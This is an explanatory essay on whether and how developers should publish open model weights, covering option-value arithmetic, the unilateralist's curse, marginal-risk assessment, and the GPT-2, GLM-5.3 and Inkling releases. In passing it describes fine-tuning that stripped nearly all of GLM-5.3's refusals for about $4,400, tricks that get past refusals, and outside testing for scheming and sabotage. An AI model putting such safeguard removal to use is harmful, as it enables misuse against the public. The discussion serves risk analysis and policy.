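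Enforcing a ban would reduce privacy, because cloud providers would have to look at what their customers are running to find the banned model. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

People outside the United States and China have another reason to object, because most of the strongest models come from those two countries. At the G7 summit in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned about the damage if America could cut off access "from one day to the next". A French hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to worry about such an order from Washington, and inno3 argues that openness therefore protects against unpredictable regulation.

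The protection lasts only as long as the hospital is satisfied with the model it has. It still depends on foreign companies for better models and on American chip designs to run them. National Law Review reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop the most advanced AI, and that some supposedly independent national models are adaptations of Chinese ones. If China adopts its draft controls, the hospital could keep using its current Qwen model indefinitely but might need the Chinese government's permission to get the next one.

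## How should a developer decide on a release that cannot be undone?

Until a developer publishes its model, it holds every copy and can still change its mind. After that, neither the developer nor a government can do much about the copies. Economists studied irreversible decisions long before anyone published model weights, and concluded that keeping a choice open has value if the person choosing expects to learn something.

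### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible projects such as building on wild land. A country that leaves a valley wild this year can still build there next year, but if it builds, it can't get the wild valley back. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because they can act on what they learn. Economists call this option value. A simple average of gains and losses leaves it out, and it exists even for someone who isn't particularly cautious.

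Here is the same reasoning for a model, with invented numbers and two periods. Publishing the weights now brings benefits worth 10 in the first period. In the second period, the model turns out to be harmless with probability 0.8 and brings 10 more. With probability 0.2, somebody uses it to cause serious harm, for a loss of 50. Publishing now is therefore worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 8.

The total is positive, so a developer that only compared publishing with doing nothing would publish.

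Now suppose the developer hosts the model first. This brings only 6 in the first period, because customers can't run the model privately or adapt it freely. But if the trial reveals whether the model is dangerous, the developer can publish it in the good case and keep it back in the bad one:

6 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 14.

If the trial reveals nothing, publishing in the second period has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the developer keeps the weights private. The whole plan is then worth 6, and publishing at the start, which is worth 8, is now the better choice.

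A real trial will fall somewhere in between. Suppose it catches a dangerous model with probability q and never raises a false alarm. A developer that publishes unless the alarm goes off can expect

6 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 50 = 4 + 10q.

This is more than 8 if q is above 0.4. In this example, hosting first is better if the trial would catch a dangerous model more than 40% of the time.

The example favours publishing by assuming that a model which stays hosted earns nothing in the second period. If it earned another 6, hosting would be worth 12 even if the trial were useless. But the example also assumes that the developer will act on bad news. A company that has already promised people the weights may publish them anyway, in which case it gains nothing from whatever it gave up by waiting.

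### What can a hosted trial teach?

Someone can accept this arithmetic and still favour publishing immediately if they think developers would learn too little about altered copies from a hosted trial.

A trial shows what customers ask for, which tricks get past the model's refusals, and whether it can do things its developer had missed. But customers can't edit the weights, and someone who plans to misuse the model in private has no reason to practise where the host can watch. A host that also sells fine-tuning learns somewhat more, since it can see what people try to train the model to do. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy from an American company that publishes its own models, lists hosted fine-tuning among the possible stages of a release, along with monitored API access and vetting defenders.

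The developer can also attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This shows what an altered copy could do, but not how many people would make one or what they would use it for. It also weakens the case for a hosted trial, because the developer can do it before anyone outside has access, and anything it finds no longer has to be found in the trial.

Both methods are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

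Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run the test, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money and time. A model that gives no useful help to a novice with a free weekend may still help a trained team with a year and a laboratory. Describing the attacker would therefore make the result harder to overstate, though it wouldn't make the test more sensitive.

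Waiting can also help even if the developer learns nothing, provided other people use the time to protect themselves. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Suppose repairs made during a hosted period cut the loss in the example from 50 to 25. Even after a trial that revealed nothing, publishing in the second period would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 3. The whole plan would be worth 9, slightly more than publishing at the start.

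### The most optimistic developer decides

So far the example has had one developer. With several, caution by most of them may not be enough.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take an action alone, and their estimates of its value differ, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic member goes ahead. Nobody has to be reckless or malicious for this to go wrong. Suppose that ten developers each hold a similar model that would do more harm than good if it were public. Each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one of them does so is

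1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks. They could discuss the decision first or put it to a vote. If the ten developers published only when at least six of them approved, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 1 in 7,000. A developer that can't consult its rivals can still ask itself why none of them has published such a model, since they may have seen a danger that it missed.

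Developers use many of the same tests and read each other's reports, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That makes the chance of at least one wrong release lower than 65%, but it also makes a vote less useful. Rivals may also have held back for commercial reasons unrelated to safety. The curse works in reverse when anyone can block a release. If ten independent reviewers each had a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good model, they would block it 65% of the time.

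Developers don't currently vote on one another's releases or even apply the same tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may have had good reasons to think their models were safe, but outsiders have to trust their judgment.

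### Compared with what?

If another company has already published a similar model, withholding one more may protect nobody. This is the reasoning behind marginal-risk assessment, which Kapoor and colleagues set out in 2024. They proposed six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how great the risk is without open models, given search engines, existing software and other tools.
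3. Find out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of how much the open model adds.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against the list and found that most had skipped several steps. Studies commonly showed that a model could produce something dangerous without checking whether people could get it elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the added risk of open models to be low for automated hacking, where defenders could use the same tools, and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Their conclusion about sexual images has held up well. Their conclusion about hacking was about the models of 2024, and GLM-5.3 is a good reason to reassess it using the same steps.

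The answer depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with. An open model that is only as capable as a hosted one adds little risk if attackers can easily get the hosted model to help them, but a lot if the host would catch them. Zhang notes that researchers often struggle to agree on a baseline, and Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. Özcan and colleagues add that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models, a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and with no outside oversight.

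Risk can build up if developers judge each release against the best model already public, because each release can raise that baseline. Suppose they accept a release if it is no more than 10% better at some harmful task than that model. Ten releases that each follow this rule could make the best public model 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as good at the task as the one they started with.

The rule's defenders can correctly reply that each developer was right about its own decision, because holding back one model would have achieved very little when a near equal was already available. This is why the problem is hard for companies to solve individually. A developer could at least compare its model both with today's models and with a fixed point, such as what people could do two years earlier. It could also set an upper limit on harmful ability that doesn't change when a rival publishes something.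 Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend should change their threshold for release.

### GPT-2 and GLM-5.3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each release was irreversible, but those before November exposed only weaker models. Unlike a hosted trial, staging a release by size also lets people download and alter the smaller versions, so OpenAI and its partners at several universities could study open copies before deciding about the next size.

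OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had already trained and published their own copy of the full-size model, so OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from the public by withholding its own. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. The danger of GPT-2 now looks exaggerated, but the delay did little harm, and nobody could be sure in February how a release would turn out.

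Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by audience instead, first letting selected security partners test the model in controlled settings and then offering wider access through its API. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by 28 August 2026, two weeks after the announcement. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai increased the later stages of training. The improvement can't have been a complete surprise, because Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks.

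All of the improvement came from this later training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already published in June. A company with enough skill and computing power could have tried to produce the same improvement from the public file. Publishing GLM-5.2 therefore also gave others a start on something like GLM-5.3, which is a reason to judge a model partly by what further training could make of it.

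Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It said its GLM models had found over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them critical or highly serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It also acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control what people did with the weights.

Two weeks is still very little time for defence. The maintainers of a large open-source project might fix a flaw that quickly, but many organisations using the software will take months to install the fix. The delay can't have done much to strengthen the model's refusals either, since Anthropic's researchers later removed nearly all of them for about $4,400. Repairs to other people's software will outlast those refusals, so a longer delay would probably have been most useful to the people making repairs.

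*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. But a company committed to publishing its models can restrict access only until it publishes them.

### The rules behind Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Under its policy, the company considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, meaning whether organisations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress. It plans to widen access in stages, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage and using what it learns to guide the next. It accepts that defenders need capable models to prepare, and that wider access also lets in more people who might misuse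 them. It therefore wants to move through the stages quickly, before the lessons from each go out of date.

Neither Inkling model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add materially to the risk from existing open models. It ran its own tests on weapons, hacking and other misuse, including a mix of harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Among them, FAR.AI checked whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research checked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become.

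The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. This was essentially a marginal-risk assessment, but the company also sensibly gave separate consideration to the model's ease of customisation and its ability to handle images and sound, because these features can make harm easier even when a model is no more capable than its rivals.

Thinking Machines Lab wanted to publish Inkling and chose its own baseline, so its process has the weakness that Özcan and colleagues saw in OpenAI's. The outside testers reduced that weakness but didn't remove it, because the company still made the final decision. The policy will face a harder test when the company has a model clearly ahead of every open rival and can no longer say that similar risks already exist.

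### Three zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in 2026 tries to turn such judgements into a procedure. It sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | What the developer has concluded | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies with their safeguards removed | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
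| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take precautions | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while considering publication |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for something like hacking or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables, and how well society can absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and to set the limit lower than they would for a hosted model, so an ability that is tolerable behind a host's safeguards may be too dangerous to publish. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model or the release plan.

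These are good rules, and the green zone sets a demanding standard. But the framework calls for an overall judgement rather than a score for each consideration, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the best hosted models, and those well below that level get only light checks. If the best hosted models keep improving, a future model could be well below them and still be more dangerous than anything on the market today.

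The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to weights. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai published the full weights two weeks later. Staging makes a yellow-zone model safer only if something changes between stages, such as defenders fixing the flaws the model can find. Otherwise, staging only postpones the risk. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework's only remaining options are measures elsewhere in society, because nobody can reverse the release.

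Z.ai helped write the rules that people might use to judge its own releases. That is a reason for outsiders to check how it applies them, although publishing its standards does make a company easier to criticise. As Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want common standards that set the strictest conditions for the most capable models.

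### The industry letter

In July 2026 the argument about open weights became political. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction Chinese companies that publish such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

On 24 July, 25 organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August, the letter had more than 200 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

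Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open models let universities, small companies and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. They say competition among models spreads to chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers costs. They also say customers keep control of their data and what they build, and aren't locked into one provider.

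The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can. They add that closed models aren't automatically safe, since people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If an economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

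The letter is persuasive about access and competition, but it is weakest where it prefers protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard can be reasonable for a hosted model, because the host can respond once someone demonstrates a harm, but nobody can recall published weights, so for a published model the demonstration may come too late to matter. The signatories could answer that people can imagine harms from almost anything, as happened with GPT-2, and that a rule based on imagined harms would stop every release. A developer's own worst-case tests offer some middle ground, because they can demonstrate a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

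Many of the signatories would gain from what they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, cloud companies rent out the machines, and start-ups save money by using free model weights. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it may explain why they say more about competition than about what would justify holding a model back.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied three days later in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied wanting a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition.

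His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the worst such model might be one that nobody outside the government ever sees. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious faults. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this case, because developers can't easily guard, monitor or withdraw them. But stopping American businesses from using open models wouldn't reduce this risk, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

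He proposes three measures instead:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China
- acting against large-scale distillation
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities

The tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China. He thinks this may be possible, because China doesn't want anyone to make biological weapons with AI either.

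Amodei uses biology as his example of a field where wide access could favour attackers. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Developing a defence and physically distributing it to people would take years, even with an effort like the American Covid vaccine programme. In software, by contrast, a defender with the same model can find the same flaw and repair it.

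Both sides therefore oppose a ban and could accept some kind of testing, but they differ over what to assume while the evidence is missing. The signatories would want a good reason before anyone restricts a model, while Amodei would want a test before anyone publishes a very capable one. He says the question of added risk should be settled by testing instead of in advance. But if tests can't show that a model is safe, somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and he doesn't say in his reply how to decide that.

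David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is concerned that this kind of scrutiny could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Exempting weaker models would answer part of that objection, but it wouldn't help a small company that built a very capable model.

### What staying closed costs

A developer that keeps its weights avoids one irreversible mistake, but it also imposes costs, mostly on other people.

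Withholding the weights prevents outsiders from doing or repeating some research. Tse and colleagues also mention the loss to people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve, such as speakers of less common languages. These losses are hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. But they found few studies of what open weights contribute to the economy, so they had to infer it from the value of open-source software and open science, which may be a poor guide.

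Keeping a model closed also leaves customers dependent on its provider. The suspension of Fable 5 showed customers worldwide that one government letter could end their access to a model. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which its founder, Jie Tang, called partly a response to recent restrictions on American AI services, according to Dataconomy. Some work can also need open models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's examples include analysing sensitive data and authorised security testing. Hugging Face needed an open model for both reasons when it investigated the attack on its servers.

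Keeping the strongest models closed also concentrates power in the companies that run them and the governments that can give those companies orders. This complicates the argument from option value, because concentrated power can also be hard to undo. If a few companies became so dominant that nobody else could compete, publishing some weights ten years later might not restore competition. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's reasoning favours the choice that keeps more possibilities open, which isn't always keeping the weights private.

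In the example, suppose that lost research and dependence reduce the first-period value of hosting from 6 to 3. For hosting first to be the better plan, the trial would then have to catch a dangerous model more than 70% of the time, instead of 40%. If hosting were worth nothing in the first period, hosting first would only be as good as publishing at once, even with a perfect trial. A developer that leaves out these effects because they fall on other people will wait too often. Leaving out harm to strangers leads to the opposite error of publishing too often.

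A developer can reduce the drawbacks of keeping a model's weights private. It can give researchers deep access to the model on its own machines, and let several cloud companies run the model so that one company's failure doesn't cut everyone off. It could also promise to publish the weights when it retires the model, after testing them as it would any other release. By then, stronger open models would often be available, so the added risk might be small, and customers who relied on the model could keep using it. Rivals would also see how the company builds its models, which may be why such promises are rare.
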